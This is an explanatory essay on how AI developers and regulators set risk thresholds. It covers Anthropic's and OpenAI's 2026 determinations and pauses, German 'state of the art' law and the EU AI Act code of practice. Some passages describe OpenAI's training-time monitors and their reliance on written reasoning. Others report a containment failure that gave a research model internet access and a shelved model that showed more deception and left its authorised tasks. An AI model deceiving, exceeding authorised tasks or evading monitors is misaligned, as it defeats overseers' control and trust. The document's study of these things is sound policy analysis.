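Investors learned before most other people that Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, is dated October 26 and, according to Zinner, included a warning that the company might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On November 2 Anthropic added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment on November 10, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

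Anthropic wrote in its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers.

The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out. One is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, which makes sense because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. A company that waited for a clear trend would recognise the acceleration too late.

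A forecast is much harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The determination did not by itself require Anthropic to slow down. At this threshold the company plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and Risk Reports with outside review. Its promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead will seldom apply if American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Amodei wrote later that month.

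Even Anthropic's duty to obtain an outside review is a little unclear. Its policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning a model that has crossed the research threshold, but Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that meets it.

### What Anthropic paused in November

On November 30 Amodei described several voluntary steps, which press reports partly ran together. There were three separate delays.

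Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop. He gave no date for ending the pause.

The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

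Finally, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model follows people's intentions and values. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic could extend it.

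Amodei did not attribute any of the three to a numbered rule or a named threshold. The pause in releases resembles the old policy in that the company is holding models back until the safeguards catch up. But Anthropic set the standard for the classifiers, judged that they fell short, and will decide when they are good enough.

The pause has some visible drawbacks for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. But investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the business much, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

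Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that postponing pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research carries on, though he suspects this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from a speculative model, but the reasoning behind the comparison is sound, since pausing one activity causes little delay if the researchers can work on something else.

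Mowshowitz (2026) argues more broadly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that setting an example for competitors doesn't justify racing them if safety at the leading company is still far from adequate. A month earlier, he had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own, apart from bringing in outside evaluators (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The November delays count against that prediction, though only slightly if Lifland's estimate is right.

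### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a more direct test because its framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, models learn by trial and error. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead.

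Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* that many other jobs also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI therefore halted much of its development, but not all of it. Whether that satisfied its own rule depends on how much work "further development" covers, and only OpenAI could decide that.

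OpenAI announced on the same day that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's reason was that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is believable, since a company that writes a rule before it has any experience of the danger may well write a bad one. But the timing meant that the same executives were deciding both whether a model had reached the limit and what the limit should require.

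The new safeguards concern OpenAI's own training and testing more than its customers. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step as it generates text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the training run or evaluation (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). This stopping rule is much more usable than the one in the framework because it specifies an event, a deadline and an action.

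However, the investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing. Pachocki said that OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. OpenAI told reporters it would not pass the cost directly on to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

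Anthropic responded to the August pause by arguing that its own safeguards prevented the sort of misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary. Its delays in November did not fit that argument well. It paused releases over misuse by customers, but it also postponed pretraining, partly to improve the next model's alignment. Axios observed at the time that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

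OpenAI confirmed its model's Critical designation, the highest level, on September 1, though the definition requires enough judgment that the company had some room to conclude otherwise. It still released a later version in the Astra line, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Delays without a capability threshold

Two other interruptions at OpenAI in September had little to do with its capability thresholds. From September 20 to October 1, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a containment failure gave a research model limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

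During the same period, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are failures of behaviour, whereas the framework's High and Critical levels measure what a model can do.

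Of all the decisions in 2026, this one came closest to how people usually imagine a safety threshold working. OpenAI tested a finished model, judged it inadequate and did not release it. But there was no published pass mark to compare with the result, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether a slightly better one would have been released.

### Bending under pressure, or paying without compulsion

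The timing of developers' changes supports the view that thresholds bend under pressure. Anthropic removed its promise to pause before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been hardest, and it narrowed the research threshold four months before declaring that threshold met. OpenAI started rewriting its framework as Astra approached the Critical level. There is no public case from 2026 in which a written capability threshold alone kept a model off the market.

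The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because people tend to discover the faults in a definition when a real model gets close to it, so a conscientious company would also make many of its revisions then. The direction of the changes is more informative, but it is mixed. Anthropic loosened its policy by giving up the most demanding commitment and narrowing one threshold, but tightened it by giving its trust more power over outside reviews and lowering the level of harm in its weapons threshold.

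Anthropic also declared the research threshold met when it could have waited. GovAI's point about incentives may explain this, since Anthropic had less reason to avoid a declaration once it no longer threatened to stop the company's work. Under this arrangement, the public gets a more candid account of the risk but a weaker guarantee that the company will act on it.

The opposite reading is that both companies made substantial sacrifices voluntarily. OpenAI gave up a planned release, weeks of training and a good deal of computing power. Anthropic delayed launches and reassigned more than 100 people. These sacrifices matter in an industry where a lead lasts a few months, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that safety policies are only for show.

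These decisions may not have been entirely voluntary, however. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that are hard to see from outside. Both companies acted in a year of serious incidents. On the day of Anthropic's market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

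The evidence better supports the conclusion that the companies showed restraint mainly through case-by-case judgment. They used their thresholds to decide where to look for risks and sometimes which safeguards to build, but the costliest delays mostly resulted from an incident, a bad test result or an executive's view that the safeguards were not good enough. Relying on judgment lets companies respond to dangers their policies don't cover, but they can also change that judgment without breaking a rule. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and that it may extend the current training delay if "we are not satisfied" with its progress by January. In both cases, Anthropic decides whether the condition is met.

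## What does a "state of the art" clause require?

A "state of the art" clause requires companies to match the most advanced practice, but it doesn't fix a level of risk. The legislature leaves engineers, regulators and courts to work out what that practice is at any given time. Companies therefore can't change the standard themselves, as they can when they write their own thresholds.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, explains in *Implementing the "state of the art"* that lawmakers like the phrase because technology develops faster than legislation. Lawmakers rarely define it. In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, Schmitz found no binding definition in the EU's laws on data protection, network security or electronic communications, although all of them rely on the phrase. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its own definition.

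### Three grades of strictness

German law has a more developed scheme. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a decision about a nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court described three ways for a statute to refer to technical practice, each stricter than the one before.

The lowest grade is the "generally accepted rules of technology", meaning methods that most practitioners accept and that have worked in practice. To apply this standard, an authority only has to find out what most practitioners think, but the standard lags behind new developments.

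The "state of the art" is the middle grade. It covers the most advanced methods that work, even if hardly anyone has adopted them. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, adds that trials must have shown them to be suitable in practice. Authorities and judges find this grade harder to apply because they can no longer rely on majority opinion alone.

The highest grade, the "state of science and technology", requires whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. Ernst Benda, then the court's president, explained in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981) that the authority must refuse the licence if a necessary precaution is not yet technically possible. According to Marburger, an outsider's findings count in principle as much as the prevailing view if experiments have confirmed them.

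The grades would impose quite different duties in the novice case, where a developer must decide whether to release a model that might help an amateur make a pathogen.

| Grade | What the developer must match | In the novice case |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Proven methods that most practitioners accept | The filters most developers already use |
| State of the art | The most advanced methods that trials have shown to work | The best filter in the field, even if only one developer uses it |
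| State of science and technology | Whatever the latest reliable findings show to be necessary | Enough protection to practically rule out an attack; if nobody can build it, no release |

A safeguard usually moves down this scale as it ages, from research to the market and then to general acceptance, until experts no longer recognise it. English wording can blur the grades. For instance, the German environment ministry translates the highest grade as the "state-of-the-art of science and technology". An AI law that used "state of the art" without defining it could therefore mean either of two very different duties.

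### The Kalkar reactor

In December 1972, German authorities issued a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in light of existing science and technology, which is the highest of the three grades. An appeal court nevertheless thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a technology this dangerous, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

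The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that parliament had to decide for itself whether Germany would use nuclear energy at all, because the decision would affect citizens so deeply, and that parliament had done so by passing the Act. Parliament did not also have to write the safety standard. The court reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both the technology and the protection of citizens, and called them "regression at the expense of safety". It considered the executive better able than a legislature to keep reassessing the risks and adjusting the safeguards. The court accepted some legal uncertainty as a result, but said parliament might have to reconsider its policy if unexpected developments called it into question.

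The farmer could not demand a reactor with no risk, because the Act let an authority grant a licence even though nobody could exclude future damage with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower it had to be. In the translation in *Constitution and Laws*, the environment ministry (BMUV) guide to nuclear law, a licence requires that harm be "practically ruled out". Any uncertainty beyond that results from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens have to bear it as "a socially acceptable burden".

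The court gave no number for "practically ruled out", and lawyers soon disagreed about what it meant. Read literally, the decision does not allow cost to be considered. Marburger found that hard to believe, because engineers can almost always make a plant a little safer by spending more. He thought that efforts could stop once an accident was sufficiently unlikely and further precautions would cost too much for the safety they added, which is close to the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Benda accepted that cost could help to define where the residual risk begins, but not that it should decide whether a precaution was necessary.

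Marburger also recognised that under the clause somebody still has to decide whether unacceptable danger begins at 1 in 100,000 per plant per year, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. He regarded this as a value judgement. In the Kalkar case, the court left that judgement to the executive, which could make it case by case without publishing a figure. Marburger defended open clauses in general, but conceded that their sheer number could make the legislature appear to be avoiding its political responsibility.

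### Who fills in the standard

Officials and judges seldom have the expertise to decide what a "state of the art" clause requires, so they turn to technical rules written by private standards associations, such as DIN in Germany, or by official expert committees. Benda warned that these rules largely determine the state of the art in practice and can even keep it from advancing.

Under the prevailing view of the German constitution, a statute could not adopt whatever rules a private association might write in future, because that would let the association make law. A statute could instead presume that the published rules reflect the state of the art, and let a court hear evidence that they don't. Benda also wanted the committees to include minority views among the experts.

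German cybersecurity law lets operators of critical infrastructure, or their associations, write a security standard for their own sector and submit it to BSI, which decides whether it is suitable. Schmitz points out that industry associations want approval for what they already consider best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. Associations can reduce this problem by working openly. TeleTrusT, an IT security association, says in *State of the art* that it evaluates each measure by a standard method, publishes the result and puts its guidance up for public discussion.

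EU law on industrial pollution comes closer to a fixed requirement. It uses the phrase "best available techniques", which Directive 2010/75/EU defines as the "most effective and advanced stage" in the development of an industry's methods. A technique counts as available if the industry could adopt it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and benefits into account. It does not have to be used in the country concerned, as long as the operator has reasonable access to it.

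The directive bases emission limits and other permit conditions on these techniques, which the EU identifies through an official procedure called the Seville process. This gives a factory's operator figures to meet, which an inspector can check by measuring what comes out of the chimney.

The figures depend on what a good plant can achieve at reasonable cost, not on how much illness its neighbours should have to tolerate, so they are still not a risk threshold. Under a similar procedure for AI, a regulator might require every developer's filters to stop a stated share of test attacks, based on the best results in the field. The regulator could set that share without estimating how many attackers there are. Of the models in this section, this seems to me the most useful for AI, because it turns a vague duty into one that an outsider can test.

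### Two tugs without radios

American courts deal with the same problem in negligence cases, usually after someone has suffered a loss. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932).

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of weather forecasts that a station at Arlington broadcast twice a day. The masters of the two tugs missed the broadcasts because the only radios on board were their own private sets, which were not working.

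The court rejected the defense that the industry had not yet generally adopted radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Industry custom is good evidence of what is prudent, but "Courts must in the end say what is required".

Lawyers remember the case for that principle, but the court could have decided it on narrower grounds. Hand found no general custom about radios, since one company supplied them and the rest left the matter to their crews. A suitable set was also cheap and reasonably reliable. The court therefore held the other companies to a precaution that a competitor had already taken, and did not have to decide what to require when nobody has an adequate remedy for a danger.

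The radio would have given the masters a reason to wait, though it would not have made the barges any stronger. Tests for dangerous capabilities can likewise give a developer a reason to delay a model's release, so a developer that neglected the best available tests could be at fault even if its filters were as good as anyone's.

### Complying and still being dangerous

The technique has two advantages for AI. First, the required standard rises as the field improves, so a developer whose filters were adequate in January may have to improve them in June because a competitor has shown that better ones work. Second, the two lower grades require no risk estimate. In the novice case, a regulator could compare the developer's safeguards with the best in the field without estimating how many people want to make a pathogen.

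Not requiring the regulator to estimate the risk is also the main weakness of a "state of the art" clause, since a regulator who never estimates the risk may not notice that it is too high. The University of Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit*, a guide to German workplace safety, describes the state of the art as a relative level of protection, based on comparing the solutions companies already have. According to Marburger, the law permits whatever risks remain after a company has complied, and people have to accept them.

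Take the earlier formula for the novice case, with 50 attempts a year and a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year on the added risk of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose that the best safeguards in the field stop nine attempts in ten, and that the model raises each remaining novice's chance of success by 1 in 5,000. The added risk is

50 × 0.1 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 1,000 per year.

This risk is ten times the limit, yet the developer complies with the clause because nobody has better safeguards. If its next model raises the chance of success to 1 in 500 and safeguards have not improved, the risk grows to 1 in 100 per year and the developer still complies.

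The clause can also be too strict. Another developer has a much weaker model, which raises each novice's chance by only 1 in a million, and safeguards that stop eight attempts in ten. Its added risk is 50 × 0.2 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000 per year. That is well within the limit, but the developer still fails the clause because its safeguards are below the state of the art. A proportionality rule would help. EU data protection law, for example, requires companies to weigh the state of the art against the cost of a measure and the risk involved. Applying such a rule requires at least a rough assessment of the risk.

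The objection is much weaker against the highest German grade. A regulator applying the Kalkar standard could refuse to allow the first model's release because even the best safeguards in the world were not good enough. But it would first have to decide whether an attack was "practically ruled out", which requires both estimating the risk and choosing an acceptable level. A clause that avoids those questions cannot let a regulator reject the best available safeguards as insufficient.

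### When the regulated companies define the practice

A handful of companies build frontier models and design most of the safeguards that a regulator would use for comparison. Suppose there are five, and their filters stop 90%, 80%, 80%, 75% and 70% of dangerous attempts. A state-of-the-art clause would push the other four towards 90%. If the leader had spent less on safety and reached only 80%, then 80% would have satisfied the law, and twice as many attempts would get through everywhere. The leader has some reason to hold back, because any improvement it demonstrates becomes a legal duty for it too. But it might also welcome a rule that forces its competitors to catch up.

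Existing practice partly supports the objection. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored only about half marks in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. A duty to match the best existing statement of risk tolerance would hardly require a developer to set a numeric limit.

There are good replies to this objection. The middle grade is already based on the best methods, not the usual ones, and regulators can look beyond the companies they supervise. According to *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office (BAFU), authorities in Switzerland and the three other legal systems it examined must determine the state of the art from developments worldwide. For AI, a standards body could include safeguards from university laboratories or security firms once trials had shown that they worked. Courts can also reject an industry's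 usual practices altogether, as Hand did in principle.

Each of these has limits in a field as concentrated as AI. Schmitz raises the possibility that a tool is not really "available" if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms, and a developer might refuse to sell its best filter to rivals. The *Hooper* court could point to cheap radios, but a judge in an AI case might find that the only better safeguard was one a competitor had kept secret.

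Courts also tend to act only after harm has occurred. Marburger observes that paying for damage is often cheaper than preventing it, so liability alone does not guarantee enough safety, and compensation would be a poor answer to a pandemic. The farmer at Kalkar could go to court while the reactor was at the construction stage because it needed a licence he could challenge. Without some form of approval before release, people at risk from an AI model would have no comparable decision to contest.

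## How did the European Union decide who sets the threshold?

The European Union lets developers choose how much risk to accept, but expects developers to justify the choice, assess the risk by state-of-the-art methods and show their reasoning to a regulator. The AI Act, a binding law, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can do so. One draft of the code invited the regulator to say what level of risk is unacceptable, but the final version dropped that passage.

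### What the AI Act requires

*Article 55* of the Act gives the providers of these models, meaning the companies that put them on the market, four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether from the model's development, its release or its use.
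- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties sets a limit on the remaining risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and fundamental rights, among other things, but does not specify a number of deaths or a probability. The phrase "state of the art" appears only in the first duty, so it governs how providers test a model, not how safe the model has to be.

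The Act leaves the details to a code of practice under Article 56. A provider can show compliance by following an approved code or by meeting a harmonised standard, a European technical standard. A provider that meets such a standard is presumed to comply. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider has obeyed the Act.

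### Who wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose independent experts to write the code. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), it selected them for expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on assessing systemic risk, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, had co-written the 2024 paper that described regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

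The drafters received 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held workshops for the companies that build the models and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. Parliament did not vote on the code. The AI Office and a board of member-state representatives had to assess whether it was adequate, but outside experts did most of the work on a question the legislature had left open. In the Kalkar case, the German court had accepted a similar delegation, but that one was to the executive.

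### How the drafts changed

In November 2024, the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) told signatories to sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity. At least one tier had to mark a level of risk that would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The drafters did not define that level and asked respondents what the tiers should be, and whether a standard or consensus was already forming.

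The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released in December 2024, came closest to an outside limit. Signatories would define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible, and would follow any available AI Office guidance on matters including "the choice of unacceptable level of risk".

That passage would have given the AI Office a way to set a common level for every signatory without a new law, but it would not have limited anything by itself, because no such guidance existed. A common scale would also have made companies easier to compare. For example, a regulator could have checked whether OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's first weapons threshold allowed the same amount of risk.

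The same draft proposed dozens of numeric targets but none for harm, so a developer could have met them all and still released a dangerous model. It suggested that 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier should be state of the art, and that developers should spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as on their largest non-safety project.

The drafters removed the targets in March 2025 and tightened the reporting duties instead. According to Lexis+, a legal information service, the new approach has providers define the criteria for judging whether safeguards have made a risk acceptable, and separate acceptable tiers from unacceptable ones.

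The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) followed in July. It omitted both the common scale and the reference to guidance on what level of risk is unacceptable. It requires each signatory to "describe and justify" how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable.

| Question | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
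|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the tiers? | The developer | The developer, following AI Office guidance where available | The developer | The developer |
| Does the text fix a level? | No, but one tier must be "intolerable" | No, but it calls for a common scale where possible | No | No |
| What must be measurable? | Indicators for sources of risk | Progress towards numeric targets, mostly for process | Numeric targets removed | The tiers, which must refer to model capabilities |
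| What if the risk is too high? | Stop, unless better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis justify going ahead | Stop until safeguards bring the risk down | Keep risks "within acceptable levels" | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Where does "state of the art" apply? | The draft asks for "best-in-class" evaluations instead | Frameworks, evaluations and safety mitigations | Evaluations, among other things | Frameworks and methods of assessment |
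| How does it treat a similar model? | Less thorough evaluation | Less thorough evaluation, if most safety researchers would expect a similar risk | "Safe originator models" inform the analysis | Several exemptions, after a formal comparison |

The final code also narrowed the kinds of threshold a developer can use. The December draft would have allowed tiers based entirely on expected harm. Under the final text, signatories' tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include risk estimates. For four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), signatories cannot replace these tiers with other criteria. Making capability thresholds compulsory and risk thresholds optional roughly matched what companies were already doing.

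The rule for handling unacceptable risks became stricter. The first draft let a developer proceed based on a cost-benefit analysis. The final code lets signatories continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If not, they must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A developer could still weigh the benefits when it chooses its criteria for acceptable risk.

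The drafters fixed a level only for security. The December draft called for protection in line with SL3, the third step on a security scale from RAND. The final code instead describes the attacker to defend against, a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. This shows that the drafters were willing to set concrete requirements. They could start from a published scale for security, but nothing comparable existed for acceptable risk.

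### What respondents asked for

Most of what is known about the first round comes from the drafters' notes in the second draft, which do not name the respondents. Some respondents wanted more detail about the required safeguards and clearer definitions of phrases such as "state-of-the-art model evaluations". Others objected to a rule that a company's safety report for the AI Office must be the same document that the company used for its own decision. The drafters removed the rule after these respondents argued that it might lead legal departments to insist on approving research into systemic risks before the research began.

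The November draft told developers to specify when their decisions would need input or authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office. In response to feedback, the December draft clarified that developers only had to disclose whether they had any such arrangement. The final code keeps that weaker duty, so a company can comply by stating that its decisions need no outside input or authorisation.

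By the third draft, the disagreement was mainly about how much the code should demand. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called some provisions overly complex, inflexible or beyond the requirements of the Act, and argued that they would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefit. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk then fell from 16 to 10, which is consistent with that criticism, although the drafters had planned to simplify the text anyway.

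Civil society groups had different concerns. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted the code to reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them. Its director compared the code to safety standards for car engines, because a single model can underlie thousands of applications. In its commentary *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, criticised the choice of risk categories and the weaker transparency requirements, which it considered a problem for smaller organisations.

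The November and December 2024 drafts also included large-scale illegal discrimination among the main systemic risks, but it is not among the four in the final code. Developers must still consider discrimination when they look for other risks. If they identify it as systemic, they may use criteria other than capability tiers, which is sensible for a harm that depends more on how a model behaves than on how capable it is.

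### State-of-the-art methods, "appropriate" safeguards

The final code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The two definitions resemble the middle and lowest grades in German law, respectively. They address one objection to state-of-the-art clauses, that companies could keep the standard low merely by agreeing among themselves.

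This definition is more demanding than the one for evaluations in the December draft, which was based on what most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best methods. It is also vaguer, because a regulator could apply the December definition by surveying researchers, but to apply this one it would have to argue about where the forefront lies.

The definition applies mainly to methods. Signatories must have a state-of-the-art safety framework and use at least state-of-the-art techniques to evaluate models, construct risk scenarios, estimate risks and test whether safeguards work. The safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In December the drafters had wanted state-of-the-art safeguards too.

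A preliminary clause partly fills the gap. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But "often" leaves room for exceptions, so a developer with the best tests in the field and only average filters might reasonably argue that it complies, provided it can justify the remaining risk.

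### Models that resemble a safe one

The final code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the report. Models on the market before the code was published in July 2025 also qualify, even without such an assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

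The developer then compares the two models and must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no difference between the models, such as in their safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

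If a model passes for a given risk, its developer does not need to have independent evaluators assess that risk or give outside researchers free access to monitor it after release. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the regular six-monthly report updates. The developer still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The rule limits the marginal reasoning described earlier. A developer must have enough information about the reference model, including access to its parameters, to carry out the full assessment on it. Developers will normally have this only for their own models and perhaps for some open ones, so they cannot justify a model by claiming it is no riskier than a rival's secret one.

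But the baseline can still rise gradually, as in the earlier example of successive releases. If each new model raised the risk by 2%, an increase its developer considered immaterial, and then became the reference for the next, the risk would be about 22% higher after ten models. If the reference model loses its safe status, the code does require the developer to find another reference or complete the skipped work within six months.

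The code is more permissive about theft. Its security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. However, one careless open release can therefore lower the security required of every developer whose model is less capable.

### The novice case under the final code

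Suppose two developers have trained identical models that might help a novice make a pathogen. Neither has a suitable reference model, so each must complete the full assessment.

The code lists weapons risks as systemic, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so developers do not have to debate whether these risks qualify. Each developer writes scenarios, such as one in which a person with basic laboratory training wants to release a known virus, and gathers information about how often people might attempt this and where they get stuck.

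Developers then test the models. They must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the attackers in their scenarios would, and independent evaluators must normally also run tests. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. That allows time for many computer-based tests but probably not for a long laboratory trial with volunteers.

Each developer must next estimate the probability and severity of harm. Suppose both reach the earlier figures of 50 attempts a year, filters that stop nine in ten, and an added chance of success of 1 in 5,000 for each attempt that gets through. The added risk of a mass-casualty attack is then 1 in 1,000 per year. The code allows them to report this figure or to write only that the probability is "unlikely" and the impact "high".

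The two developers have done the same work up to this point, but their acceptance criteria differ. Both have a capability tier for models that help novices, and both models have reached it. Under Developer A's framework, the risk in that tier is acceptable if filters stop at least 80% of dangerous attempts. Developer B's framework adds a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year.

The code also requires a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that get weaker, but it does not say how large. Both developers decide to allow for the filters dropping from 90% to 80%:

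- Developer A: 50 × 0.2 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 500 per year. Its filters still meet its own criterion, so it releases the model to everyone.
- Developer B gets the same result, which is twenty times its limit. It restricts the model to vetted users, and expects this to leave only two would-be attackers a year. The risk becomes 2 × 0.2 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 12,500, and it goes ahead.

Developer A has accepted 25 times as much risk as Developer B from an identical model. Both can comply with the code if their justifications are sound. Each must explain in a report to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable, how it made the decision, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. For Developer A, one such condition would be a new jailbreak that pushes the filters below 80%.

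The AI Office does not have to approve either release. It should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The first draft would have required developers to send reports before the decisions those reports supported.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the requirement to define criteria in advance an important safeguard because it stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This holds if a company keeps its framework unchanged. The company must have its framework in place at least two weeks before release, but the code does not clearly apply that interval to later updates. When a company updates its framework, it must record the changes and the reasons for them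 in a changelog, and give the AI Office access to the update within five business days. Anthropic could therefore narrow its threshold for AI research in July 2026 without breaking the code, as long as its framework remained state of the art and it explained the change.

### Who signed

By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, but Meta refused.

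Meta still has to comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the code. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They can also propose a different kind of threshold. Meta could defend the "uniquely enable" criterion in its 2025 framework, whereas a signatory would have to fit such a criterion into measurable capability tiers.

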